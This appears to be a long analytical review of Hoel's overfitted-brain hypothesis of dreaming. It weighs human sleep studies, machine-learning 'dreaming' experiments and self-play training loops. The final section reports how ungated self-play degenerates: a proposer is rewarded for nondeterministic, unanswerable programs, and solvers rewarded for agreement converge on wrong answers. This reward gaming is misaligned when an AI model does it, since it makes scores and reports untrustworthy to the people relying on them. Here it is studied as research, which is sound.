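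Before Hoel, Hobson and Friston (2012) argued in *Waking and dreaming consciousness* that without varied dreams the brain would overfit its internal model to a limited set of experiences. In their account, the brain uses sleep to simplify that model by reducing errors in predicting its own activity. Hoel objects that dreams should then become less surprising with age, but children's dreams seem duller than adults'. His own proposal requires only that dreams provide corrupted input.

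Hoel's main prediction is that losing sleep, and dreams in particular, should harm generalisation more than memorisation. A sleep-deprived person should still recall what they studied but do worse on new cases, and their mistakes should follow a pattern. He also expects heavy practice at a task to bring on dreams about it. Artificial dreams, delivered by video or virtual reality, might make up for some lost sleep, and he suggests that novels and films already serve some of the same purpose.

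### Sleep, memory and generalisation

Talamini, van Moorselaar and colleagues (2022) tested an older theory of memory in *No evidence for a preferential role of sleep in episodic memory abstraction*, but their results bear directly on Hoel's prediction. In one experiment, 37 students learned where on a screen each of 72 computer-generated faces belonged. A hidden rule linked each of three locations to a combination of age, face shape and headwear, while faces were assigned arbitrarily to the other three. Twelve hours later, after either a night's sleep or a day awake, the students placed the same faces again, along with some new ones that followed the rules.

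Sleep made no difference to how well the students placed the new faces. Accuracy across both groups barely changed, from 52.7% to 52.1%, when guessing would have given 16.7%. Sleep protected memory of the arbitrary pairings, where accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points among the students who slept and by about 11 among those who stayed awake. This is close to the opposite of what Hoel predicts, because sleep preserved memorised details without improving generalisation.

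In a second experiment, 46 people learned the positions of 64 faces on a chessboard, where similar faces clustered around hidden hotspots. Some of them then stayed awake all night. Everyone took the test 60 hours after learning, when the sleep-deprived group had had two nights to recover. People who had learned the pattern without noticing it should misplace faces towards the correct hotspot. This happened for 26.0% of faces in the sleep group and 26.9% in the deprived group, compared with 20.7% expected by chance.

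Talamini and colleagues conclude that they can rule out a medium-sized effect of sleep on generalisation. However, their test used a margin of 0.87 standard deviations, which is conventionally a large effect, so they could have missed a modest benefit.

Hoel cites older experiments in support. In one, people practised a visual task until their performance declined, and sleep restored it. The decline could be overfitting, although local fatigue might look much the same. In another, sleep did little for direct recall of word pairs but made the pairs more resistant to interference from new ones. Hoel counts this as generalisation, but it could equally be a more stable memory.

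Manassero, Giordano and colleagues (2022), in *Sleep Deprivation During Memory Consolidation, but Not Before Memory Retrieval*, measured memory and generalisation separately. The 93 participants in the final analysis heard one tone that usually came with a mild electric shock and another that never did. Some groups lost the last three-quarters of a night's sleep, either on the night after learning or on the night before the test a week later. That part of the night contains most rapid-eye-movement (REM) sleep, the stage most strongly associated with vivid dreams.

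People who lost sleep right after learning that a tone came with a shock still had a normal skin sweat response to that tone. But they responded about as strongly to a similar tone they had never heard before, while well-rested people responded less to the new tone. Losing sleep just before the test did not have this effect.

This partly fits Hoel's prediction, because memory survived and generalisation changed. But an overfitted learner should respond to the exact tone and too little to similar ones, whereas these participants generalised too widely. Hoel could reply that treating a harmless tone as a threat is also poor generalisation. In that case, the hypothesis needs to specify beforehand which kind of error to expect.

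The same study also tested false memory. Other participants heard pairs of tones and had to choose the one they remembered from the week before. If sleep preserves the gist of an experience at the expense of its details, it should make people more likely to mistake a similar new tone for the old one. Sleep loss had no clear effect on these mistakes, but with 15 people in each group, the test could have detected only a large effect.

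*Sleep loss disrupts the neural signature of successful learning* points out that tired people also do badly on tests for reasons unrelated to how their brains stored the material. Talamini's and Manassero's teams reduced this problem by giving people who lost sleep after learning several nights to recover before the test.

In *Mechanisms contributing to sleep-dependent memory generalization*, Lerner, Pilly and Moustafa (2022) give more support to the idea that sleep helps generalisation, but they link this particularly to non-REM sleep and say the size of the effects is disputed. Talamini and colleagues cite a review that found consistent results among experiments using the same type of task but different results across types. Hoel's prediction could therefore hold for only some kinds of learning.

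### Sleeping on a problem

Sleep has a better record in helping people notice a hidden rule. In the number reduction task, participants apply two simple rules to a string of digits, giving seven responses to reach an answer. As *Differential Associations of Early- and Late-Night Sleep with Functional Brain States* describes, the last three responses always mirror the three before them, so the second is also the final answer. Participants aren't told this, but anyone who notices it needs only two responses. Verleger, Rose and colleagues (2013), in *Insights into sleep's role for insight*, report that a night of sleep tripled the share of people who found the shortcut, from a base rate of about 20%.

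Insight may not require a whole night of sleep. In *Sleep onset is a creative sweet spot*, a rest that included a brief period of N1, the lightest stage of sleep, also made people much more likely to find a hidden rule. The insight came after an average of 94 further trials, not on waking, and their solving time then dropped from about 13 seconds to 4. Long REM dreams cannot explain a benefit from such a brief doze, although short dreamlike images might contribute.

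Sleep does not help with every kind of problem. *Sleep Does Not Promote Solving Classical Insight Problems and Magic Tricks* tested problems that people can solve only by looking at them in a new way, and found that neither sleep nor a break helped. The number reduction task is arguably closer to Hoel's idea, because the solver has to find a regularity in material seen many times. However, people who discover the shortcut have learned an explicit rule, which is different from doing better on unfamiliar cases.

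### Evidence about dreams

None of these experiments tested whether dreaming mattered. Hoel's evidence about dreams concerns what triggers them. Hours of playing Tetris or a skiing simulator lead to dreams about the game, and with Tetris this happens even in people with amnesia. Hoel interprets this as heavy practice overfitting part of the brain, which then produces dreams that correct the overfitting.

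Heavy practice isn't necessary to influence dreams, however. In *Experimentally inducing dreams of remote emotional memory*, Frost and Wamsley (2025) had 34 students write for five minutes about the time they had been angriest before taking a nap. On another day, they wrote about designing a college course before napping. Judges who didn't know which task came before each nap found that dreams after writing about anger resembled the memory more than the course. Five minutes of writing is too little to count as overtraining, although the students may have gone over the memory many times before.

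Repeating an activity doesn't always make people dream about it either. *A Supplement to Self-Organization Theory of Dreaming* notes that reading, writing and arithmetic seldom appear in dreams, although many people spend much of the day on them. Hoel could answer that the practice has to be new as well as repetitive. Unfinished tasks may also trigger dreams. In *The influence of intentions on dream content*, the dreams of 19 participants resembled tasks they still had to do or finish more often than tasks they had completed. The pattern appeared in an automated comparison of texts, after ordinary ratings had given inconsistent results.

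People who dream about a task tend to perform better at it afterwards. *Incorporation of fragmented visuo-olfactory episodic memory into dreams* found inconsistent results across earlier studies, five of which reported better memory in people with learning-related dreams. *A Meta-Analysis of the Relation between Dream Content and Memory Consolidation* (Wamsley and Hudachek, 2023) later combined 16 studies and, according to Frost and Wamsley, found a reliable advantage. But someone who found a virtual maze absorbing might both dream about it and learn it better, even if the dream had no effect. Improvement on the practised task is also evidence of better memory or skill, not of better generalisation.

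To show that dreams cause anything, researchers have to influence them. Konkoly, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Creative problem-solving after experimentally provoking dreams of unsolved puzzles during REM sleep*, gave people puzzles, each with its own soundtrack. During REM sleep, the researchers replayed the soundtracks for half of the puzzles each person had failed to solve. The team chose these puzzles at random, according to Northwestern University's *Dream engineering can help solve puzzling questions* (2026).

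The participants were 20 lucid dreamers, people who can realise during a dream that they are dreaming. *Sound cues may turn sleep into a problem-solving tool* (Brookshire, 2026) reports that about 75% dreamed of the puzzles, and that participants solved 42% of the puzzles that appeared in their dreams and 17% of those that did not. The Washington Post's *Why your most creative ideas may come after a night of sleep* reports that the cues worked in just over half of the dreamers. These people did better on the puzzles they dreamed about when prompted, which Konkoly described as "preliminary causal evidence".

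The researchers assigned the sounds at random but not the dreams, so a link between dreaming of a puzzle and solving it does not establish that the dream helped. People may be more likely both to dream about a puzzle they had nearly solved and to solve it the next morning. A sound may also help by bringing back the memory of a puzzle, whether or not a dream follows. In *Targeted Memory Reactivation During Sleep Improves Next-Day Problem Solving*, an experiment with 57 participants, sounds played during sleep improved solving, and the benefit did not depend on showing that anyone had dreamed of a puzzle. Even if the dreams in Konkoly's study did help, they helped with the puzzles they were about, whereas Hoel needs evidence that strange dreams improve performance on cases the dreamer has never met.

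### Rival explanations of dreaming

The leading alternative to Hoel's hypothesis is that dreams accompany the strengthening of memories. When rats sleep, some of their neurons fire in patterns that resemble the day's, which researchers call replay. Hoel objects that dreams almost never repeat a waking event, that most firing sequences during sleep are new, and that repeating a memory without the original to check it against could introduce errors. But better memory for a task after dreaming about it is at least as consistent with replay as with protection against overfitting. The case for replay would be stronger if faithful dreams helped more than strange ones and the benefit was limited to the practised material.

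The timing of dreams also seems easier to explain as part of a slow memory process. Blagrove, Fouquet and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing the Dream-Lag Effect for REM and NREM Stage 2 Dreams*, found that waking events reappeared about a week later in REM dreams but not in dreams from N2, a stage of light non-REM sleep. This delay would have no obvious purpose if dreams corrected overfitting from a day's practice.

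The synaptic homeostasis hypothesis, from Giulio Tononi and Chiara Cirelli, concerns deep sleep more than dreams. It proposes that learning strengthens connections during the day, and that slow waves of brain activity at night weaken them all in proportion, making room for more learning. This weakening would leave every decision unchanged in an artificial network whose units pass on positive signals, block negative ones and add no constant. For example, halving every weight in three successive layers would divide each output by eight but keep the outputs in the same order. Hoel points out that other kinds of unit would respond unpredictably, and that some connections grow stronger during sleep.

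Evidence that generalisation improves with the amount of slow-wave sleep, whether or not people dreamed, would favour downscaling over Hoel's hypothesis. Talamini and colleagues found such a correlation in an earlier study of naps, but people who stayed awake improved just as much, so slow waves cannot have been essential.

*Evidence for an emotional adaptive function of dreams* describes a family of simulation theories, in which dreams are believable versions of real situations that prepare the dreamer for them. In threat simulation, the situations are dangers. Hoel doubts that strategies learned in dreams would work in the real world, because dreams are so odd. If they did, people should get better at dealing with the particular danger they had dreamed about, and realistic dreams should help most. Hoel expects broader benefits, and suggests that a dream of flying may help someone keep their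 balance when running.

Francis Crick and Graeme Mitchison proposed in 1983 that dreaming removes unwanted connections. *REM refines and rescues memory representations* presents Hoel's idea as similar to theirs, but Hoel says his idea does not require the brain to erase particular memories. Evidence that dreaming about an association later weakens it would therefore favour Crick and Mitchison's proposal over Hoel's.

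Dreams may also have no function, even if the sleep that produces them does. Hoel notes that animals seem to have a drive to make up for lost dreaming, but researchers deprive them of a whole sleep stage. The later rebound shows that animals need that stage, not necessarily the experiences that come with it. Correlations between dreams and learning don't settle the question either, because they would also appear if dreams were a by-product of memory processing. The best evidence that dreams are a by-product would come from changing what people dreamed while keeping the rest of their sleep the same, and finding no effect on how well they generalised. No experiment described here isolated dreams from the rest of sleep in this way.

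### Whether adults have "collapsed"

Karpathy conflates overfitting with collapse when he claims that children have not yet overfit and adults have collapsed. Talamini and colleagues report that in their earlier work, adults' memory for individual face locations fell by about 60% over a month, while their knowledge of the underlying rules showed no significant decline. Losing one-off cases while keeping the general pattern resembles the early stage of model collapse, but it is the opposite of overfitting.

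Karpathy nearly drew this distinction. Patel suggested that children learn languages easily but forget almost everything else, that language models can recite whole web pages but are slower to grasp abstractions, and that adults are somewhere in between. Karpathy agreed that people's poor memory is an advantage because it forces them to look for patterns. On this view, adults may be more prone to overfitting than children because they remember more, not because they forget rare cases.

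Children's surprising remarks are weak evidence of flexibility. An untrained language model produces surprising text because it has not learned which words usually go together, and a child may likewise say something odd because they don't know what people usually say. Low variety in adults can be misleading too. Suppose a child tells four jokes equally often, which gives an entropy of 2 bits. An adult knows 200 jokes but tells a favourite 97% of the time and the others equally rarely. The adult's entropy is only about 0.42 bits, yet the adult knows 50 times as many jokes. To compare them fairly, a researcher would have to ask both for alternatives, or give them a problem on which the usual answer fails.

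Aging could also explain the decline in flexibility. Earlier in the interview, Karpathy said that much of what looks like learning in animals is the brain maturing. If maturation causes the decline, flexibility would fall even in someone with a very varied life. Comparing people of the same age whose lives differ in variety would help to separate maturation from the effects of repetitive experience, although flexible people may also choose more varied lives.

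Hoel's account of childhood fits poorly with Karpathy's. According to Hoel, newborns sleep 16 to 18 hours a day and spend half of that time in an early form of REM sleep, which could protect a brain that has seen very little. But children under seven seldom report dreams, and those they do report tend to be static scenes. Dreams with strange stories become common later. If the strangeness of dreams prevents overfitting, adults should be better protected than five-year-olds.

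### The sleeping brain and the closed loop

Karpathy told Patel that he was very careful with analogies between AI and animals, because evolution had built so much into animals in advance. When he later compared collapsing models with ageing people, he called the analogies "surprisingly good". They are only partly right.

Model collapse happens across generations of learners, and a rare case that one generation misses may be lost to all later ones. A person keeps the same brain from day to day, and Hoel thinks that dreams probably change it less than waking experience does. A memory missing from one night's dreams isn't erased. Reinforcement learning, in which one model keeps practising its own successful attempts, is a closer parallel to a person. Returning to a thought may likewise make it easier to return to again.

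People also take in fresh real data when they are awake. Even if they dreamed for all eight hours of the night, they would be awake for two-thirds of each day. *Effects of wakeful rest on memory consolidation* (2025) estimates that people spend about half of their waking time "offline", which leaves a third of the day for new information. In the formula from Wang's team, a loop with a one-third share of real data still improves. For a typical simple estimate, halving the guaranteed error would take eight times as many rounds, compared with four times for real data alone. The formula was not meant for brains, and nobody knows how much an hour of dreaming counts against an hour of waking, but by any plausible count ordinary human life is far from a closed loop.

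Real data can still be biased. Wang's team also showed that a loop fed by one biased source converges on that source. Someone who sees the same street, the same colleagues and the same news every day receives plenty of real data, but only about a small part of the world. Hoel starts from this problem, and it is a sound reason for Karpathy's advice to talk to other people.

Karpathy used "entropy" both for what people get from conversation and for what dreams might add. A friend can tell someone a joke they have never heard, but a dream cannot supply new facts about the world, because the brain assembles it from what it already knows and from random activity. Dreams are off-distribution compared with daily life, but they come from the same brain that needs the variety, and Hoel himself expects them to resemble its existing representations. If a person's ideas have become narrow, their dreams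 may have narrowed too. Dreams could still act like the noise that Bishop studied and discourage the brain from relying on accidental patterns, but they would be a poor replacement for conversation.

Even the comparison with noise is incomplete, because dreams don't come with labels. When engineers distort a picture of a cup, they still label it "cup". Hoel discusses the wake-sleep algorithm, in which a network learns partly from inputs it generates itself, and the internal state that produced an input can serve as the correct answer. He thinks the algorithm makes unrealistic assumptions about the brain, but he doesn't specify what would replace it. Without some way to tell which parts of a dream to learn from, someone who dreams of flying could learn that it is safe to step off a roof as easily as they could improve their balance.

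## Tests of dreaming in machines

In a machine, a researcher can change the dreams and leave the rest of the learner's life alone, which none of the experiments on people managed. But machine-learning papers use the word "dream" for several different things. Some systems replay stored examples without changing them. Others rewrite a memory, for instance when an agent reorganises its notes between sessions. Others generate new material by combining things the model learned separately, and a few deliberately distort experience. (Dreaming Learning, the high-temperature method, fits none of these well, because its samples come from the model's own distribution and not from a day's events.)

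Hoel's hypothesis is about distortion, so a direct test has to check whether distorted experience prepares a learner for new situations better than undistorted experience does. An improvement after "sleep" doesn't support the hypothesis if plain replay would have improved the system just as much.

### An agent with corrupted nights

*Can an LLM dream?* (Zou, 2026) reports such a comparison on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The model's weights stayed fixed. It stored what it learned in a text memory, a list of notes that it read every morning and revised every night from the transcript of the day's conversations.

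For the experiment, Zou built three histories, each ten simulated days long, from LongMemEval, a benchmark of long chats with questions about what the user said. Each day contained 130,000 tokens, based on an estimate of how much an American reads or hears in a day. The memory could hold 19,500 tokens after the first night and 117,000 after the tenth, or 9% of the ten days' transcripts. These limits roughly follow how much people can recall of past days.

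Before each revision, Zou corrupted 5%, 10%, 20% or 40% of the turns (single messages from the user or the assistant) in one of two ways. The first made plausible changes by swapping a detail for one from elsewhere in the day, inventing a detail or two, or substituting a whole message from an earlier day. For example, a question about which US state produces the most peaches became a question about cherries. The second replaced half of the selected turns with passages from *Moby-Dick* and inserted random words from the novel into the rest. Adding an uncorrupted rewrite and a version with no rewrite made ten conditions, with 30 runs in total.

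The table gives the share of 84 questions per history that the agent answered correctly after the tenth night, averaged over the three histories.

| Turns corrupted | Changed details | Random text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 5% | 76% | 78% |
| 10% | 71% | 77% |
| 20% | 69% | 70% |
| 40% | 60% | 76% |

With no rewrite, the memory held only the latest messages that fitted, and the agent answered 14% of the questions. Recall clearly fell when details were changed at the highest rate. Random text had no consistent effect. Recall dipped to 70% but was back to 76% when the amount of random text doubled, so the dip was probably chance.

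Each history included 12 facts about the user that nobody stated as instructions, to test whether the agent could apply what it had learned. One user, for example, only ever had about 15 minutes at a time, and mentioned having to leave a plant half repotted. An agent that has learned this should split later jobs into short parts. With an uncorrupted rewrite, the agent acted on 64% of the facts in tasks similar to the original conversations and 53% in tasks of a different kind. With corruption, it acted on 53% to 64% in similar tasks and 36% to 44% in different ones.

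No type or amount of corruption improved transfer, and all eight corrupted conditions did worse than the uncorrupted one on tasks of a different kind. But scores varied so widely among the three histories that the experiment doesn't establish harm. It could also have missed a modest benefit.

### Why the agent could ignore *Moby-Dick*

Random text did little damage because the model detected that it didn't belong. Although the prompt had never mentioned corruption, after nine nights of 40% random text in one history, the memory held 112 notes marking content as corrupted and no text from *Moby-Dick*. The memory from a run with 40% changed details held only one such note.

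The agent handled plausible errors much worse than random text. Some questions had answers that appeared in several turns, and the corruption changed some of these turns but left at least one intact. The agent got 75% of these questions right when nothing was corrupted and 79% with 40% random text, but only 40% with the same amount of changed details. It often used a wrong detail from one turn even though the correct one appeared in another.

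Hoel's mechanism assumes a learner whose knowledge comes only from its daily experience and its dreams. Before the experiment, Claude had already been trained on enough text to recognise that a whaling story is out of place in a chat about houseplants. It probably also had the skill that the transfer test measured. Once the notes include the fact that a user has only 15 minutes, splitting a job into short parts takes general ability, which nightly edits could not improve. Zou offers this explanation but did not test it.

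The fixed weights are as much of a problem. Bishop's result depends on many noisy copies of each example, whose random errors largely cancel, but the agent saw only one version of each day, so an error such as a mention of cherries was not averaged out. Hoel thinks dreams add distorted experience to what the brain has already learned while awake, whereas here the corrupted turns replaced the real ones before the agent could store them.

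A text memory also doesn't blend similar experiences the way people's memories do. People who study a list of related words often remember a related word that wasn't on it. The agent never made this mistake in any condition, because it couldn't read back a word it had never written down.

The agent may not have been overfitting at all. With an uncorrupted rewrite, it did 11 points better on familiar kinds of task than on unfamiliar ones, but the standard deviation of this gap across histories was 13 points. The rewrite prompt also already included instructions to keep the gist and let one-off details fade, which is much of what distortion was supposed to achieve.

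### Distorted practice in video games

An earlier experiment used neither pretraining nor fixed weights. In *Do Agents Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2024) trained agents from random weights on four games from ProcGen, a set of simple video games with program-generated levels. The agents practised on 200 levels of each game and were tested on the full range.

During the "day", an agent played a million steps of the real game, far fewer than the usual 25 million, and trained a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. During the "night", the agent practised for another million steps inside the world model. Researchers often call this kind of practice dreaming, but they usually try to make it as realistic as possible.

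Franceschelli and Musolesi distorted agents' imagined episodes in three ways. The first method replaced about half of the variables describing the current scene with random values. The second, called DeepDream, exaggerated whatever features the image-processing network responded to. The third changed the scene so that the agent expected to do much better or worse, which could make goals or obstacles appear or vanish. Other agents practised in undistorted imagined episodes or kept training on experience recorded during the day.

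In the two games with rare rewards, imagined practice improved agents about twice as much as training on recordings did, but distorted episodes did better than undistorted ones only "by a very small margin". In the two games with frequent rewards, imagined practice of any kind helped little and could make agents forget what they had learned. Mixing the three distortions brought no further gain.

The small margin is weak evidence for Hoel's hypothesis, but it isn't strong evidence against it either, because few steps were distorted. Each imagined episode lasted 16 steps, and each step had a 1 in 16 chance of distortion, so about $(15/16)^{16}$, or 36%, of the episodes contained no distortion.

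Even the undistorted episodes were somewhat strange, because they began from random states of the world model rather than from scenes the agent had visited. This change alone improved the agent's scores. Hoel could count a random starting point as dreamlike, but it might equally have helped by giving the agent practice in a wider range of ordinary situations. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

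### Two kinds of sleep in a model of the visual cortex

Deperrois, Petrovici and colleagues found clearer effects in a simplified model of the visual cortex (*Learning cortical representations through perturbed and adversarial dreaming*, 2022). Their model also includes a correct answer for the brain to learn from when it dreams, which Hoel's account lacks.

The model has an encoder, which compresses an image into a code of 256 numbers, and a generator, which turns a code back into an image. While awake, it learns to reconstruct the images it sees and stores their codes. In simulated non-REM sleep, it retrieves one code, generates an image from it and blacks out parts of that image. The encoder is then trained to recover the stored code from the altered image.

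In simulated REM sleep, the model blends the codes of several memories with random noise and generates an image from the blend. The encoder learns to distinguish these images from real ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the encoder classifies as real. To do this, the generator has to learn how real scenes fit together.

The researchers trained the model on unlabelled images, using small photographs and pictures of house numbers. A simple classifier could then identify the contents from the model's codes with about 59% accuracy on the photographs and 79% on the house numbers. Without REM sleep, accuracy rose more slowly and stayed significantly lower. REM sleep based on single memories, with no blending or noise, also slowed learning, and accuracy on house numbers never caught up with that of the full model.

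Removing non-REM sleep made little difference on complete images, but when the researchers covered parts of the images, accuracy fell much faster than in the full model.

The non-REM phase is closer to Hoel's idea because it corrupts a real memory. But its benefit is narrow, since training on images with missing patches made the model better at handling such images. Removing the whole phase removed the replay as well as the missing patches, so that comparison doesn't show that the distortion caused the improvement.

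The REM result is better evidence for recombination than for strangeness. The generator is trained to produce realistic images, and its images became more realistic as training went on. Hoel, by contrast, thinks that dreams help because they depart from waking experience.

### Recombination in language models

In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) use a sleep phase to turn a language model's recent knowledge into lasting changes to its weights. Some parts of the model update often and others rarely, and each update to a fast part can overwrite recent knowledge. Before such an update, the system adds a small block of new weights to a slower part. It trains only this block, using the old version of the model as a teacher, until the expanded model predicts tokens and continues texts much as the teacher does. The fast part can then update without erasing that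 knowledge from the model.

The next stage is called dreaming. Given a passage, the model writes several pieces of training text about it. While writing, it also draws on randomly chosen "experts", sub-networks that normally handle other material, so that unrelated knowledge can mix in. The system keeps the texts that look most useful for training, plus a few at random for variety. It fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each text and rewards the text if the copy does better on the task. The model then learns to write more texts like the rewarded ones. Most of this follows an earlier method called SEAL.

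The team tested whether a model could learn from 200 passages and then answer 974 questions about them without rereading the passages. The original model got 31.9% right, SEAL 43.2% and the full sleep system 46.2%. Removing dreaming cut the score to 36.2%. Removing only the random experts cut it to 44.7%, a loss of about 15 questions. When the model learned one passage at a time, the full system scored 48.9%, compared with 35.7% without dreaming and 48.0% without the random experts.

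The step that most resembles a dream contributed little, and most of the benefit came from writing study material and checking whether it worked. Removing dreaming also removed the extra training text and the computing time spent on it, so the ten-point drop does not come from a comparison with equal text and computing time. On a set of abstract puzzles, the full system succeeded 80% of the time and SEAL 72.5%, but the test used only eight puzzles. The passages and task scores come from outside the model, so the loop is not closed. Behrouz and colleagues did not compare distorted replay with faithful replay.

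Zahn, Evans and Eagleman (2026) argue in *Discovery by Dreaming* that the purpose of an offline phase is recombination, and that the phase helps when it connects knowledge from different fields, not when it rehearses a single field. Their system adds three kinds of data to fine-tuning: paraphrases of earlier examples (replay), different but plausible answers to them (counterfactuals), and ambiguous or deliberately difficult examples (edge cases).

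Within one field, none of the three had a clear effect. Combining fields also made almost no difference at first in three models with 8 to 72 billion weights. After the team doubled the capacity of the small set of weights it was training in the smallest model, Llama 3.1, the model with the extra data scored 5.6 points higher on average over five runs than the same model without it. When the team paired the material at random instead of by real links between fields, the gain was 1.7 points, so extra text alone doesn't seem to explain the result.

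However, the gain did not appear at the same capacity in models with 70 and 72 billion weights. Among other small models, the extra data consistently helped one and harmed another. In Llama 3.1, the gain appeared after 141 training steps but was gone by 282. Some of the gain also came from having fewer answers that repeated endlessly, and the team estimates the real improvement in accuracy at 3.4 to 4.0 points.

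The gain was larger on school maths problems, at 14.5 points, but overall accuracy was lower at the higher capacity than at the lower one. So the dream data may have limited the damage from fine-tuning more than it taught the model to transfer knowledge.

The paper's introduction also reports that replay, edge cases and counterfactuals were each harmful alone (−21.4%, −14.8% and −1.0%) but produced a 7.2% gain together. These figures come from earlier single runs that Zahn and colleagues have since retracted. They now describe the effect sizes as hypotheses, so the figures are no basis for choosing a mix of dream data.

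One of the paper's controls happens to test distortion by substituting and inserting words in the cross-field material at a rate of 50%. The average gain was 5.5 points, almost the same as with intact text but much more variable. When the changes included deletions, at a rate of 25%, the gain fell to 2.3 points. Neither version did better than the intact material, which is some evidence against Hoel's prediction in a learner whose weights do change. But this learner was also pretrained, and random word changes only crudely imitate dreams.

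The paper's theory has a more basic problem. It proposes that the gain from combining fields $A$ and $B$ is at most

$$I(A;B) - \mathrm{red}(A) - \mathrm{red}(B)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, $\mathrm{red}$ measures how redundant a field is for the model, and every term takes the model's current weights as given. To prove that rehearsing one field cannot help, the researchers set redundancy equal to entropy, $H$. But if the same definition applies to two different fields, the limit becomes

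$$I(A;B) - H(A) - H(B) = -H(A,B)$$

which is never positive. The proof would rule out any gain from combining fields as well, including the one the team reports. The researchers present the theory as an interpretation, so this doesn't undermine the experiment, but it does leave the contrast between rehearsal and recombination without a theoretical explanation.

### Replay without a night

Hoel limits dreamlike training to sleep because it would endanger a waking animal, but an artificial network may not need a separate sleep phase. Zhang, Zhang and Xu built a network that replays old examples while processing new ones (*Replay in the Silent Degrees of Freedom*, 2026).

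The network learned handwritten digits two at a time and then had to distinguish all ten. Networks trained like this usually forget the earlier digits, so this one stored 1,000 old images and replayed 16 alongside each batch of new ones. In its hidden layers, replay could change only connections that were not in use for the current images. Units that had just been active also stayed inactive during the next batch, which made more connections available for replay.

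The network identified 91.6% of the digits with replay only during waking. Networks that replayed only during offline "nights" identified 88.5% or 89.0%, depending on their size. Adding nights to the waking replay raised the first network's score only to 92.4%, so the researchers call the offline phase "nearly redundant at this buffer size".

Waking replay used about twice as many old images as the offline nights did. When it was limited to nearly the same number, its accuracy fell only to 91.1%, but it still needed many more updates and took about six times as long to train. On a second set of test images, the larger network with offline nights came within 0.3 points of waking replay. It is therefore safer to conclude that waking replay can match offline nights than that it is generally better.

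Each round of replay changed the network's answers for only about 0.3% of the images it was processing. An AI system may therefore be able to consolidate what it has learned without disconnecting from the world, at least in a small task like this one. The network replayed exact copies, so this result doesn't count against Hoel's hypothesis about distortion. But the same method could replay distorted images, which would help separate the value of distortion from that of going offline.

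### What a fair experiment would need

The learner should get most of its knowledge from its own days. Zou plans to fine-tune a small open model every night on clean or corrupted transcripts, so its weights would no longer be fixed, but it would still have its pretrained knowledge. Training a small model from scratch would avoid both problems. Researchers could also set the days in an invented world whose facts contradict common knowledge, so that the learner can't easily tell a distorted event from a real one. Zou also speculates that distortion helps more when a learner starts out knowing less, which researchers could test by giving otherwise identical models different amounts of pretraining.

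Every version of the learner should learn directly from the same real experience during the day. At night, one version would replay that experience faithfully and another would replay distorted copies, with new distortions each time so that individual errors can cancel. Both should use the same amount of computation, including any used to produce the distortions. The ProcGen experiment comes closest to this design because its agents practised for the same number of steps whether or not their episodes were distorted, though producing the distortions took extra computation.

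A third version should use an ordinary remedy for overfitting, such as dropout or Bishop's penalty on steep curves. If it did as well as distorted replay, the experiment would confirm that the learner needed protection from overfitting but would give no reason to use dreams for it.

The faithful version also has to overfit, doing clearly better on practised situations than on new ones, or the distortion has nothing to correct. Hoel's hypothesis then predicts that distortion will raise performance on the new situations and reduce it only slightly, if at all, on the practised ones. A smaller gap would not be enough, since distortion could close the gap just by making the learner forget what it had practised. The new situations should also differ from the daytime experience in ways that the distortions didn't include, unlike the missing patches in the model of the visual cortex.

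Such an experiment would need many more than three runs per condition. In Zou's experiment, the uncorrupted rewrite's score on unfamiliar tasks had a standard deviation of 17 points. If the difference between faithful and distorted replay varies that much across histories, an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point benefit would require about 25 histories.

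## Self-play: filtering tasks and grounding them in outside material

The systems that "dreamed" all had some real experience to replay or distort, but a model in self-play may have none, because it sets its own tasks. Outside material can still enter the loop as a check on the tasks, as source documents for them, or as human-written examples.

### One round of self-play

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) studied a loop in which a language model learns to predict the output of short Python programs. The model first acts as proposer and writes a program and an input. For example, the program might return `sorted(word)[-1]`, which sorts the letters of a word alphabetically and picks the last one, and the input might be "goblin". Software called the executor runs the program and gets the output "o". The executor runs each program twice, and a gate admits the task to the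 training data only if both runs succeed and give the same output.

The same model then acts as solver. It sees the program and the input but not the output, and makes 16 attempts. Suppose 12 attempts give "o" and 4 give "n", the last letter of "goblin" itself. If the reward comes from the executor, "o" gets 1 and "n" gets 0. In another version the reward is agreement, meaning the share of attempts that gave the same answer, so "o" gets 0.75 and "n" gets 0.25.

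The proposer gets a higher reward for harder tasks. The solver makes eight further attempts, and the proposer's reward is 1 minus the share that succeed, so six successes would give a reward of 0.25. The reward is highest for a task that the solver always fails, even if the task has no right answer.

A loop like this can produce a narrower and narrower range of tasks even if every task passes the gate. The proposer might keep the program and change the word to "gremlin", or write a longer program that compares the letters one by one and keeps whichever comes later in the alphabet. The longer program looks new but exercises much the same skill, and the executor would still accept it.

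When the solver is rewarded for agreement among its attempts, it can also settle on wrong answers. If 60% of its attempts give the wrong answer "n" and the rest give "o", "n" earns more reward. If training kept each answer with a probability equal to its share, the share of "n" would rise to 69% after one round and 96% after three.

### Training with and without the gate

Pu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, under several combinations of rewards. With the gate off, every response in a readable format entered the training data. The proposer's reward depended on which of the solver's attempts succeeded, as checked against either the executor's output or the output the proposer had claimed. The table gives accuracy on separate test tasks, for Python and for a simpler version of the task.

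| Gate | Proposer's reward based on | Solver's reward based on | Python | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | Executor | Executor | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Executor | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Own claim | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Executor | Executor | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Own claim | Executor | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Executor | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
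| Off | Own claim | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

Accuracy in Python rose from 0.14 to between 0.67 and 0.71 with the gate on, and fell below 0.01 in all four runs with the gate off. Results on tests of predicting a program's input and of writing code followed the same pattern.

In the third gated run, the executor only decided which tasks to admit and never gave either role the right answer. Accuracy still came within four points of the run with executor-based rewards for both roles. Sharpening can achieve this if the model's most common answer is usually right. Base models often fail to answer in the required format, so some of the gain may also have come from learning to do so.

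The ungated runs failed in two ways. When the solver was rewarded for agreement among its attempts, they agreed almost completely within about 200 steps, and almost all of them were wrong. When the reward came from the executor, the training data filled with programs whose output changes from run to run. For example, Python can print the letters in `set("goblin")` in a different order each time. No solver can predict the order, so the proposer's rule gives such a program a high reward, and the output of any single run is unreliable as the correct answer. Even the two-run check can't catch all of these programs, since one that prints "heads" or "tails" at random would pass half the time.

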